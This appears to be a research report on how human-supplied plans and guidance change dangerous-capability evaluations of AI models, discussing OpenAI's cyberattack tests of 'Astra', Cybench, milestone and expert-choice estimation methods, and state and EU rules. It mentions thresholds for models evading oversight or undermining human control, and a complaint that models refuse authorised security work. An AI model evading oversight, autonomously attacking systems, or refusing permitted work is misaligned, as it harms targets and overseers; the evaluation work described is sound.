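The expert-led tests matched the threshold much more closely. OpenAI notes that when security researchers work with AI, they usually direct the agent, share ideas, point it to a part of the software they know well and keep it out of dead ends. OpenAI prohibited all of this in these tests and let the experts supervise only for safety and to check the results. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and working copies of the software, along with standard research tools and web access. It had to do any planning itself and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are AI agents working under it.

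One target was a browser. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The other target was the core of an operating system, where Astra found several previously unknown flaws and turned one into a working attack within 12 hours.

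It is unclear whether the request to adapt the attack counts as human intervention. The experts were mainly correcting a problem with the test, since the copy of the browser was part of what Astra had been given. They also gave Astra a new goal without suggesting how to reach it. But moving from a weaker target to a stronger one is a sensible way to divide a hard task, and here people set that order, apparently by accident. The browser result does not show whether Astra would have succeeded if it had started with the official release, a complication that the operating-system test did not have.

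OpenAI's public explanations of the finding use looser language than the threshold. *Path to Astra* and the *Safety overview* (2026) both describe Astra as able to find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed guidance on one step in ten would fit that description but would not be working "without human intervention". The difference matters little for Astra, because the expert-led tests followed the stricter wording, but it could matter for the next model if someone treats the public explanation as the threshold.

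The evidence is weaker on how many well-defended systems Astra could attack. The threshold requires "many", and OpenAI's experts reported on two. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI says its own targets were hardened, so the two sets of results are somewhat inconsistent.

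In biology, OpenAI treated Astra as High, a level defined by help to novices, but none of the four tests it ran for this level involved novices. Astra answered questions about laboratory work and fixing failed experiments, and OpenAI compared its scores with experts' scores. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers because a model trained to refuse may decline questions it could answer correctly. On one set of questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%. Astra exceeded the warning mark on three of the four tests. OpenAI called the High classification precautionary and said that further laboratory studies of people working with the model might change it.

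For a threshold about helping people, OpenAI mainly tested the model alone and drew on earlier studies of laboratory work done with a model. A model that knows how to solve a problem can probably help a novice with it, but the novice may not know what to ask or may misunderstand the answer. Conversely, a model that fails a question alone might succeed after a novice mentions something the question left out.

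### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

OpenAI describes the precaution it took with Astra as a more general practice. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it says it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also warns that some of its tests can only rule a threshold out, so doing well on them does not show that a model has reached it.

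Google also makes doubt part of the definition of one of its tracked levels. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. Its policy at the time required it to explain the main misalignment risks once a model crossed a certain threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that this was getting harder to establish with confidence and depended on more subjective judgment than it liked. It therefore took much of the required precaution anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

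Under this practice, assisted success can matter even where the threshold excludes human help. Suppose a model fails a long task alone but completes it after an expert supplies one missing step. The model has not shown that it can do the task "without human intervention", so the assisted result doesn't meet the threshold. But a developer that has to rule out the ability would struggle to argue that the model is nowhere near it, especially since further training or a better scaffold might supply that step. The assisted result can therefore still be a reason to apply the safeguards.

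### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 leaves the thresholds themselves to developers. It defines the catastrophic risks that they have to address, and that definition treats human involvement differently from one danger to another. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve at least one of the following:

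- expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control.

For weapons, the definition can be met even if a person does most of the work, provided the model's help is expert-level. "Expert-level" refers to the quality of the help, whoever receives it. For cyberattacks, the model must act largely by itself. A criminal who plans a devastating attack and closely directs a model through each step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, while a terrorist who uses a model in the same way to make a weapon does not.

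OpenAI covers more than this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework's cyberattack category includes making attacks significantly easier for malicious people, regardless of who directs the work. For loss of control, OpenAI shortens California's phrase about oversight, intervention and supervision to "autonomous conduct".

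New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, makes a similar distinction. It covers very serious harm from creating or using such weapons, even if the model's help is below an expert's level. It also covers crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

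The EU's code of practice deals more directly with testing. Signatories commit to eliciting a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misuse actors realistically could, and to testing the model with scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use. For a misuse scenario, this suggests that testers should supply a plan if the people in the scenario could write one. Anthropic adopted a comparable standard in 2024, when it replaced some fixed testing rules with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. Google promises to use scaffolds and other additions suited to each risk scenario, so that its tests cover the systems people are likely to build with a model. None of these commitments covers how testers should treat a human-written plan when the scenario has no human in it.

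### Cases that the wording leaves open

The friend with the holiday receipts could put all five steps into one opening message and leave the model to do the rest alone. Whether the model would then be working "without human intervention" depends on whether instructions given before it starts count as intervention. In ordinary English they don't, because to intervene is to step into something already under way. But the model would not have been "given only a high level desired goal", because the message contained the plan.

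OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks uses both phrases, but in separate conditions, and a model needs to meet only one condition. On a literal reading, a model that requires a detailed plan at the start could still meet the condition about finding and exploiting unknown flaws. It could also meet the condition about automated laboratories in the Critical level for biology, because that condition doesn't mention a high-level goal. OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra by giving it only a goal, but the threshold doesn't require later testers to do the same.

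The case is harder to classify when the plan is stored in software. A company could save the friend's five steps in a file that the model opens whenever it sees a folder of receipts. The file is arguably a tool, which OpenAI's wording allows, but a person still broke down the task. If a different model wrote the steps, no human would have intervened, but the model under test still wouldn't have done its own planning. The classification would then depend on whether "the model" in the threshold means one model or a system of several.

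Supervision is a problem mainly for the legal definition. OpenAI's experts watched Astra for safety and could presumably have stopped it, but they gave it no ideas, so in OpenAI's terms it worked autonomously. Under California's statute, someone who watches a model and can stop it may be providing meaningful oversight, even if they never intervene. The statute describes a real-world incident, not a test, so a developer would have to consider what the model could do unsupervised.

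People can also help by having the model try again. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely, and software identifies the successful attempt. If an expert had to identify it instead, that help would come only after the model had finished, and it is unclear whether it would count as "intervention".

Physical work in an automated laboratory raises the same problem. The wording of OpenAI's threshold doesn't distinguish between someone who refills a machine on a model's instructions, who has literally intervened but contributed no expertise, and someone who notices a machine making a strange noise and adjusts it, who may have rescued the whole experiment.

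Managers are the difficult case in AI research. Anthropic's replacement measure covers research scientists and research engineers, and Google's covers teams of researchers. If the models did all of that work while a handful of executives still chose the projects, they would have replaced the staff, but people would still be deciding how to divide the research. How much that matters depends on how detailed the executives' instructions are. A forty-page research plan is closer to the friend's list than a goal like "Make the next model better at mathematics" is.

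## Tests in which the evaluator supplies the steps

Testers can find out how much a human-written plan matters by giving a model the same task with and without one. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) did this in *Cybench* with 40 hacking exercises from four professional competitions. In each exercise, a competitor looks for a flaw in a practice system and uses it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest exercise and almost 25 hours on the hardest. The eight models they tested are long out of date, but later tests have run into most of the same difficulties.

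### Cybench's three scores

In unguided mode, the model gets a short description of the exercise and the files that go with it, and has to find the flag. In subtask mode, it also gets a series of questions, one at a time, that lead up to the flag. One exercise has five questions, starting with which file contains the login details and ending with "What is the flag?" The model gets one attempt at each question and moves on to the next even if its answer was wrong.

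Zhang and colleagues report three scores for each model. The unguided score is the share of exercises in which the model finds the flag without the questions, and the subtask-guided score is the share in which it finds the flag with them. The subtask score is the average share of questions it answers correctly, including the last one. The results below are from one attempt at each exercise, with numbers of flags in brackets.

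| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% (7) | 15.0% (6) | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% (5) | 17.5% (7) | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% (4) | 12.5% (5) | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% (4) | 10.0% (4) | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% (3) | 15.0% (6) | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% (3) | 5.0% (2) | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% (3) | 5.0% (2) | 11.7% |
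| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% (2) | 7.5% (3) | 8.2% |

Four models found more flags with guidance, three found fewer, and o1-preview found four with or without it. Across all eight models, guidance raised the total from 31 flags to 35, out of 320 attempts. Most of the changes for single models are one or two flags, which could easily be luck.

The model o1-preview answered more of the questions than any other but came only fifth on flags found with guidance. An evaluator who measured ability by the share of questions answered would have called it the most dangerous of the eight. It could often do much of an exercise without finishing it. On the hardest exercise, the questions pointed to the right technique, but no model carried it out.

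Guidance did slightly extend what the models could solve. Without it, no model solved an exercise that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes when it had guidance.

Zhang and colleagues then ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o again with four different scaffolds, this time keeping the best of three attempts. With guidance, GPT-4o found more flags under every scaffold, while Claude found more under two and the same number under the other two. Claude did best with a scaffold that let it manage a terminal session more freely. There, guidance raised its score from 20.0% to 27.5%, or from eight flags to eleven. One of those eleven came from an exercise that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours. In the first experiment, Claude had found one fewer flag with the same guiding questions than without them.

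### What else differed between the modes

The two modes also had different step limits, a step being one command or answer. An unguided model could take up to 15 steps per exercise, while a guided model could take up to five per question. The exercises have 171 questions in total, a little over four each, so a guided model had about 21 steps on average, and 25 on the exercise with five questions. But it could use only five of them on the last question, while an unguided model could use most of its 15 on whichever part was hard. The limits could therefore have favoured either mode, depending on which parts of an exercise were difficult.

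The questions also gave away answers. In the exercise with five questions, the second asks which file contains a certain flaw, and GPT-4o got it wrong. The third asks about the flaw and names the file. GPT-4o answered that question and the remaining two correctly, so it got the flag. The list of subgoals had corrected the model's mistake and revealed part of the solution. The question writers had worked from complete solutions, and it is hard to ask a sensible third question without presupposing the answer to the second.

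Cybench's guided score measures the combined effect of subgoals, corrections and a different step limit. A better comparison would give the guided and unguided modes the same total number of steps and word each question so that it doesn't depend on the previous answer.

### Cybench after two years

Newer models score much higher on Cybench. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports figures from Anthropic showing that, by late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored around 99% on exercises that had taken people less than 21 minutes, 50% on those of up to 90 minutes and 14% on longer ones. Guidance can hardly raise a score of 99%, so for models at this level only the harder exercises could still show how much the questions help.

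In *CT0* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a company that builds hacking models, uses the 171 questions to compare models under tight limits of one attempt, five steps and no extended thinking. The company's largest model answered 56.1% of the questions, Mistral Large 4 answered 54.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 only 29.2%. Taken at face value, Opus 5.5's score would make it worse at this than o1-preview was in 2024, which is very hard to believe. The two protocols aren't comparable, and Zhang and colleagues averaged over exercises while Mayoral-Vilches averaged over questions. Mayoral-Vilches also complains that leading models often refuse authorised security work, which may account for some of the low score. A test can therefore supply every step and still badly understate what a model could do with help.

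### A plan, and then some code

Comparing only two conditions can show that help matters, but not what the model was missing. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes tests with three levels of help. OpenAI built two simulated networks, one modelled on a small online retailer and the other much simpler, and asked the models to obtain sensitive data. The models received only the goal and a login key in the first condition, a rough plan as well in the second, and part of the code needed for the attack in the third.

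No model succeeded on either network when given the goal alone or the goal and the plan. The plan still helped o3 and o4-mini get much further on the retailer's network, because it identified the relevant parts of the network and the rough order in which to approach them. Both models then got stuck at the same later stage, but with the code they got past it and usually finished. This contrast is stronger than it looks because OpenAI gave the models twelve tries to succeed once with the goal or the plan, whereas the score with the code was for a single try.

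The models therefore needed more than the plan. They couldn't work out where to go, and once they knew, they couldn't do one of the things required there. Testing with only the plan would have shown more progress but no success, much like o1-preview's result on Cybench. If a tester had tried only the code, they would have seen a high success rate and might have attributed it to having the steps laid out.

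OpenAI did not count these successes with partial code. It concluded that the models did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations because neither had solved either network without the code. Neither model succeeded with a rough plan, so OpenAI never had to decide whether that would count.

Weaker models benefited less from the same help. On the retailer's network, the older models did not always read the code correctly, even though they had it. On the simpler network, o1 and o3-mini did finish with help. A model benefits from help only if it can use it, so the gap between assisted and unassisted performance may be small for a weak model, grow as models improve, and shrink once they no longer need the help.

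About a year later, models were completing longer simulated attacks alone. One was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on which larger budgets had brought large gains. By May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other practice network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. These results fit OpenAI's stated expectation of improvement, though they come from different networks. If assisted success tends to come a year or so before unassisted success, it would be a useful early warning, but one such sequence is thin evidence.

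AISI uses the 32 steps to measure how far a model gets, and reports no runs in which it gave them to the model as guidance. A partial score on The Last Ones is therefore unassisted, unlike a partial score on Cybench's questions. Both are usually reported as "steps completed" or something similar, so they are easy to confuse. AISI still makes the attacks easier by starting the model inside the networks, which have no active defences.

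### Notes from a previous manager

Outside hacking, *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) tested two recent models on a harmless job that a person might also do badly. GPT-6.1 Sol directed two workers in Cairo over chat for five afternoons. Its job was to have them make as many working desk lamps as possible with 7,000 Egyptian pounds, and they made two. Ahmed and Khalil then simulated the first two afternoons and ran the simulation with and without a page of notes "left by a previous project manager". The notes covered where to buy parts, who could wire them, how scarce suitable stands were, and what had gone wrong for earlier managers.

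Without the notes, Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp. With them, it delivered 9.2. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 2.2 lamps to 4.6.

Some of this gain comes from local knowledge. Nobody can deduce which Cairo electrician will wire a lamp, so lacking the address doesn't show that a model plans badly. But Sol also made errors of judgement. It turned down folding stands because they cost more than an electrical part, when it should have compared the price with its budget. In one run it turned down five stands in the first 15 minutes. Three simulated days later, it had the workers strap the lights to water bottles, and the lights lit the desk beside the page instead of the page itself.

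Opus gained less than a third as much from the notes as Sol did. Ahmed and Khalil had revised the notes twice while watching Sol, adding advice about the mistakes it made. In most of its weaker runs, Opus bought too few stands. Ahmed and Khalil had warned in the notes that stands were scarce, but had not mentioned where else to look. How much a page of text helps a model thus depends on which model's errors the writer had in mind, so it is hard to give two models equal help, even with identical text.

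These figures come from five versions of one task. Sol also played the workers and shopkeepers and graded the lamps. The simulated electricians kept their promises more reliably than the real ones had. Still, Sol delivered more lamps with the notes than without them in all five versions, and in every earlier round of testing that Ahmed and Khalil audited.

*The Agent's First Day* (2026) found a similarly large effect in a simulated workplace. Human hints, given in tiers that took over progressively more of the planning, raised an agent's average score from 0.24 to 0.83. Repeated rounds of learning from its own experience raised the score by only 0.04. The agent could not work out for itself what the hints contained, at least in the time it had. But the more planning the hints take over, the less the score reflects the agent's own ability to plan.

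Guidance can also change which model looks best. *CypherTurn* (2026) tested models on database queries over several turns of conversation, under a guided protocol and an agentic one. All but one of the leading models scored lower under the agentic protocol, by 0.14 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the exception had scored close to chance to begin with. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first with guidance, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, rose from fourth to first without it. A developer who tested under only one protocol could easily misjudge which of its models to worry about.

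Supplied steps can also make a model fail. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), GPT-5.5 carried out tasks on practice websites with and without a written guide. The guide sometimes helped, for example by keeping the two legs of a journey in the right order. But when the task was to find the nearest café to a library, an incomplete guide led the model to settle on a café it had no evidence for. On another task, the model followed the guide until it had set the dates for a sales report, but never ran the report. Something similar may explain why three models captured fewer flags on Cybench with guidance, though chance alone could explain a difference of one flag.

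The same test shows that the effect of guidance is closely tied to the action limit. Within a limit of 25 actions, GPT-5.5 solved twenty tasks with the guide that it had failed without it. It averaged 8.9 actions on these tasks with the guide and 15.0 without. In seven of the twenty unguided failures, the model reached the limit. It might have solved some of those seven without the guide if the limit had been higher. In those cases, the guide would have saved it actions but not supplied a missing ability.

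### Multiplying milestones

A guided run shows what a model can do with help, but not how likely it is to succeed alone. For a difficult task, running the whole task without help may not show this either, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail every trial. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed several ways to estimate such small chances, each to be used when the previous one gives no useful estimate.

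Testers first run the whole task several times. If the model never succeeds, they divide the task into milestones that it has to pass in order. They start the model at each milestone from a prepared state, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and record how often it passes. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

$$P(\text{task}) = P(m_1) \times P(m_2 \mid m_1) \times \dots \times P(m_k \mid m_1, \dots, m_{k-1})$$

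If a task has two milestones and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each, its chance of completing the task is $\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{20}$, or 1 in 400. A hundred runs of the whole task would have about a 78% chance of producing no successes, and only about five runs would reach the second milestone. With a hundred runs at each milestone, testers can expect about five successes at each. The total amount of testing is roughly the same, because each run covers only part of the task. In a simulation of this example, the milestone estimates had 9.5 times less variance.

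Cybench's guided score and this method both rely on steps that a person has worked out. The guided score measures how well a model performs with that help, while this method is meant to estimate how well it would perform without it. The estimate multiplies the model's chances of success at each milestone, to account for possible failure at every stage.

But that estimate is for a single attempt, and a determined user will make many. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, returned to one of DeepMind's results. On a task with four milestones, two early Gemini models had each failed all ten runs at every milestone, or forty runs per model. Phuong and colleagues had put the chance of completing the task in one attempt below 1 in 2,700. But a model with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would fail all forty runs in 2.5% of such tests, so the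 result can't rule out such a model at the usual level of confidence.

How many attempts it would then take to complete the task depends on what happens after a failure. Let $p$ be the chance of passing any one milestone, $k$ the number of milestones and $B$ the number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. When success remains unlikely, the chance of finishing is roughly

$$Bp^{k} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{(Bp)^{k}}{k!}.$$

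The left expression applies if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, and the right one applies if the model keeps every milestone it has passed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts the forty failures could cover while keeping the chance of finishing below 1%. The answer is at least 169 (or 185 with a more exact calculation) if a failure wipes out all progress, and ten if progress is kept.

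A person working with the model can make that difference without expertise in the task, as long as they can tell when a stage is finished. They only have to save each finished stage and give it back to the model after a failure. The same test record therefore supports a much weaker claim about a model with a patient user than about one that has to start again after each failure.

These estimates assume that a model does as well from a state it has reached by itself as from one that a tester has prepared. Other researchers tested this in 2024 on ten small tasks involving code, logic and arithmetic, each divided into two or more milestones. They used GPT-4o for most of the tasks and GPT-3.5 for the rest, and ran each whole task and each milestone a hundred times. Where they could, they started later milestones from the model's own earlier work. The estimates fitted well on nine of the ten tasks,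 as long as the researchers counted a run only if it passed every milestone in order.

On the remaining task, the model had to change a program, run it and change it again. It succeeded in 1% of complete runs, but the estimate based on milestones was only 0.1%. The model had passed the first milestone seven times in a hundred, with poor work that made the next stage harder. When the researchers replaced this work with a solution written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%, because the model got credit in the later stage for some of the person's skill. Errors can build up over many steps in the same way, and a tester who supplies clean starting points hides that buildup.

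In practice, it matters whether a model gets the result, not whether it passes the milestones in order. When the researchers graded only the final answer, the true success rate was above the top of the estimated range on seven of the ten tasks, because the models had found ways around the milestones. In one task, the model was meant to work in kilometres per hour but used marathons per hour instead. In another, a model that had failed the earlier part could still guess the next answer one time in twelve. DeepMind's own tasks had similar problems, such as two milestones that a model could easily pass in reverse order. The method works best when each step depends on the one before, as in setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where one has to download the software, then create the wallet, then generate an address.

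An evaluator's plan describes one way to reach the goal, and a model that scores low on it may still be able to succeed another way. The test can therefore underestimate a dangerous capability, which is a worse error in a safety test than overestimating one.

### Counting an expert's choices

If the model never passes some milestone, Phuong and colleagues use a method called expert best-of-N. Before every action, the model produces $N$ possible actions. Testers remove duplicates and rank the rest by the probability the model assigns them. An expert then picks the first one on the list that seems likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert goes, the more help the model receives.

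Choosing the option in place $i$ costs

$$\log_2\bigl(i(i+1)\bigr) \text{ bits,}$$

where one bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. The formula comes from assuming in advance that the right option is in place $i$ with probability $\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$. That gives $\frac{1}{2}$ for first place, $\frac{1}{6}$ for second, $\frac{1}{12}$ for third and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list. Picking one of 64 equally likely recipes would take six bits. Here, any of the first seven places costs less than that, and the 64th costs about twelve.

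Suppose that a task takes three actions, and the expert chooses the options in places 1, 3 and 2. The costs are

$$\log_2 2 + \log_2 12 + \log_2 6 \approx 1 + 3.58 + 2.58 = 7.17 \text{ bits}$$

after rounding at the end. Converting this back into a probability gives

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{144},$$

which is the implied chance that the model would complete the task alone.

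The method counts help even when the model needs none. At the first choice, the expert accepted the model's preferred option, but the method still added one bit and halved the implied chance of success. A task with twenty easy actions would have an implied chance of success below one in a million, even if the model always got every action right. Requiring the model to print "hello world" after fixing a bug would add another bit but hardly change its real chance of success.

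Adding trivial actions to an easy task can therefore raise its score in bits to that of a hard one. The two tasks then have the same score but very different success rates, so no formula can convert bits into a reliable probability. Changing the assumed probabilities would reduce the problem but not remove it. Choosing the model's first option would add zero bits only if that option were assumed to be always right, and any other choice would then add infinitely many.

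The researchers who had checked the milestones tried expert best-of-N on the same ten tasks. The easiest task was to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result and so on. The model completed it 96% of the time, but the method estimated a success rate of 0.4%, almost exactly what eight first choices in a row would give. For the hardest task, which the model completed 1% of the time, the estimate was 0.8%, so the method rated the model as more likely to complete the hardest task than the easiest.

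The score also depends on the expert. Two experts may disagree about which option makes progress, and nobody else can easily reproduce their choices. The number of bits also doesn't reflect the kind of knowledge the expert used. Rejecting two options because they contain an obvious typing error counts for as many bits as rejecting them because of something only a handful of specialists know, although a novice could do only the first.

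### Expert Completion Ratio

The same researchers proposed a replacement called the Expert Completion Ratio. The model again produces several possible actions (ten in their experiment), but testers keep the duplicates. The expert counts how many of the ten would make progress and continues with the best one. The fraction that would make progress is the success rate for that step, and testers multiply these rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task, as with milestones.

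If eight of ten options make progress at the first action, five at the second and all ten at the third, the estimate is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.4$. The third action is trivial and leaves the estimate as it was. (The researchers adjust the rates slightly, so that ten out of ten doesn't count as complete certainty.)

The following are five of their ten tasks. Every figure is a percentage.

| Task | Real success, milestones in order | Real success, final answer only | Milestones multiplied | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
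|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96 | 96 | 95 | 0.4 | 98 |
| Work out quantities of a gas | 58 | 91 | 56 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 46 | 79 | 39 | 0.4 | 37 |
| Find who gave no Secret Santa gift | 38 | 48 | 32 | 1.7 | 36 |
| Change a program, run it, change it again | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Over all ten tasks, the Expert Completion Ratio differed from the strict success rate by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 43 for expert best-of-N, and it used only three runs per task. Multiplying the success rates for the milestones gave an average error of only 4 points, but it used far more runs. Against the success rate for the final answer alone, the average errors were 20 points for the Expert Completion Ratio and 14 for the milestone method. The advantage of the Expert Completion Ratio is that it needs no milestones, so testers can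 use it on tasks that have no natural stages.

The method rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that an option the expert rejects would never have led to success. A model that takes a wrong turn may notice and go back, and better models do this more often, so the method probably understates their abilities more. The second is that all the options that make progress leave the model equally well placed. The expert continues from the best one, so if the others would have led to more trouble later, the estimate is too high. These errors may partly cancel, but evaluators can't rely on that.

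Nearly all ten tasks were also much easier than those that would require the method. The model succeeded at least a fifth of the time on most of them. The researchers used easier tasks because checking an estimated success rate of one in ten thousand would have taken tens of thousands of complete runs. For critical decisions, they advised against using any of these methods except running the whole task.

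## Factored cognition and the limits of solving a task in pieces

How much a human-written plan helps a model depends on the task as well as the model. A thousand strangers can count the votes in an election because each of them needs only one pile of ballots. But they could not judge the last line of a novel if each had read only one page, because the line depends on all the pages before it. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can generally be split up like a vote count, into small pieces handled by workers who never see the whole. If this holds for dangerous tasks, a model that can't complete such a task on its own could still be dangerous when used by anyone who can split the task up.

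The idea came from research on supervising AI. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed training models in a repeated cycle. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the next model to produce the combined answer directly. This could let people supervise a model that knows more than they do, because they would only have to understand one small piece at a time. Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues at the research organisation Ought tested with human participants whether the splitting works. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the pieces as "many small and mostly independent tasks", and it mattered a good deal that they were not fully independent.

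### Judges who saw one step

Ought first had people split up tasks, then in 2019 switched to splitting up the job of checking an expert's work. *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* (Ought, 2020) describes experiments with film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with a few subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes. A second expert added quotes that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. An argument passed only if the judges' combined estimates were high enough at every step.

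Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Under another reasonable rule, 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with 91% under the rule Ought chose. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

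The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The whole review showed that they were older (one had finished college), but the evidence was scattered and no short quote could correct the impression. In another review, a long paragraph made it clear that the critic liked the film, though no single sentence in it said so. The experts who wrote the arguments had read everything, so the judges were working from a careful human decomposition, but it still lost information that was clear only from the whole text.

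Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern when a model did the splitting. GPT-5-mini divided questions into subtasks and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. On questions about long texts, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than when people answered the whole question alone. It was 10 points higher on factual questions that needed a search, and no higher on three sets of questions about whether someone was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but missed whether the speaker was lying. The experiment used only 191 questions in total, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

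### The arithmetic of twenty steps

Even a task that splits perfectly can fail at any step. If a model gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any error ruins the result, it succeeds with probability $p^n$. For 20 steps at 95% each, the chance of success is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

Now suppose that the model tries each step three times and goes with the majority. The majority is right if all three tries are right or if exactly two are:

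$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.857 + 0.135 \approx 0.993.$$

Over twenty steps, that gives about 86%, though the model is no better at any single try than it was before.

The gain depends on the errors being independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time it attempts a certain step, three tries are no better than one. Voting can even lower accuracy. The last four rows below assume that the model is right only 40% of the time on one of the twenty steps, and that its wrong answers to that step all agree.

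| Twenty steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 36% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 86% |
| Majority of three, same mistake every time | 36% |
| One hard step, one try per step | 15% |
| One hard step, majority of three | 31% |
| One hard step, majority of 101 | 2% |
| One hard step, up to ten tries and a reliable check | 99% |

If the model's most common answer to a hard step is wrong, that answer is almost certain to win given enough votes. If a person or program can recognise a right answer, the model needs to find it only once. Many steps allow neither voting nor checking. Two plans for running a lamp workshop will never match word for word, so there are no identical answers to count, and nobody may know which plan was better until the lamps are finished. An error in such a step passes unnoticed into all the later ones.

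Real models do not follow $p^n$ very closely either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models from 2025 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts. They argue that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they tip it into a wrong answer. Their formula for accuracy contains a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For $q=2$ it reduces to

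$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the length of the task. With $r = 0.0001$, for example, accuracy is practically 100% at length 20, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 91% at length 20 and 40% at length 200. If Raju and Netrapalli are right, a model can look flawless on short pieces and then deteriorate faster than multiplication would predict.

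### Supplying the plan and testing the execution

A model can fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do or because it can't keep doing it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the first problem by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

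All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best model's accuracy on the total fell below half within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the more new ones the models made. This affected even very large models, but not models trained to reason before answering.

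Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one go. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In preliminary tests, majority voting helped only marginally.

If accuracy per step is constant, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability $s$ is about

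$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99% reliable on each step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable has an even chance of completing 693. A developer who tests only single steps could therefore see almost no difference between two models, even though only the newer one can complete a long dangerous task from a plan.

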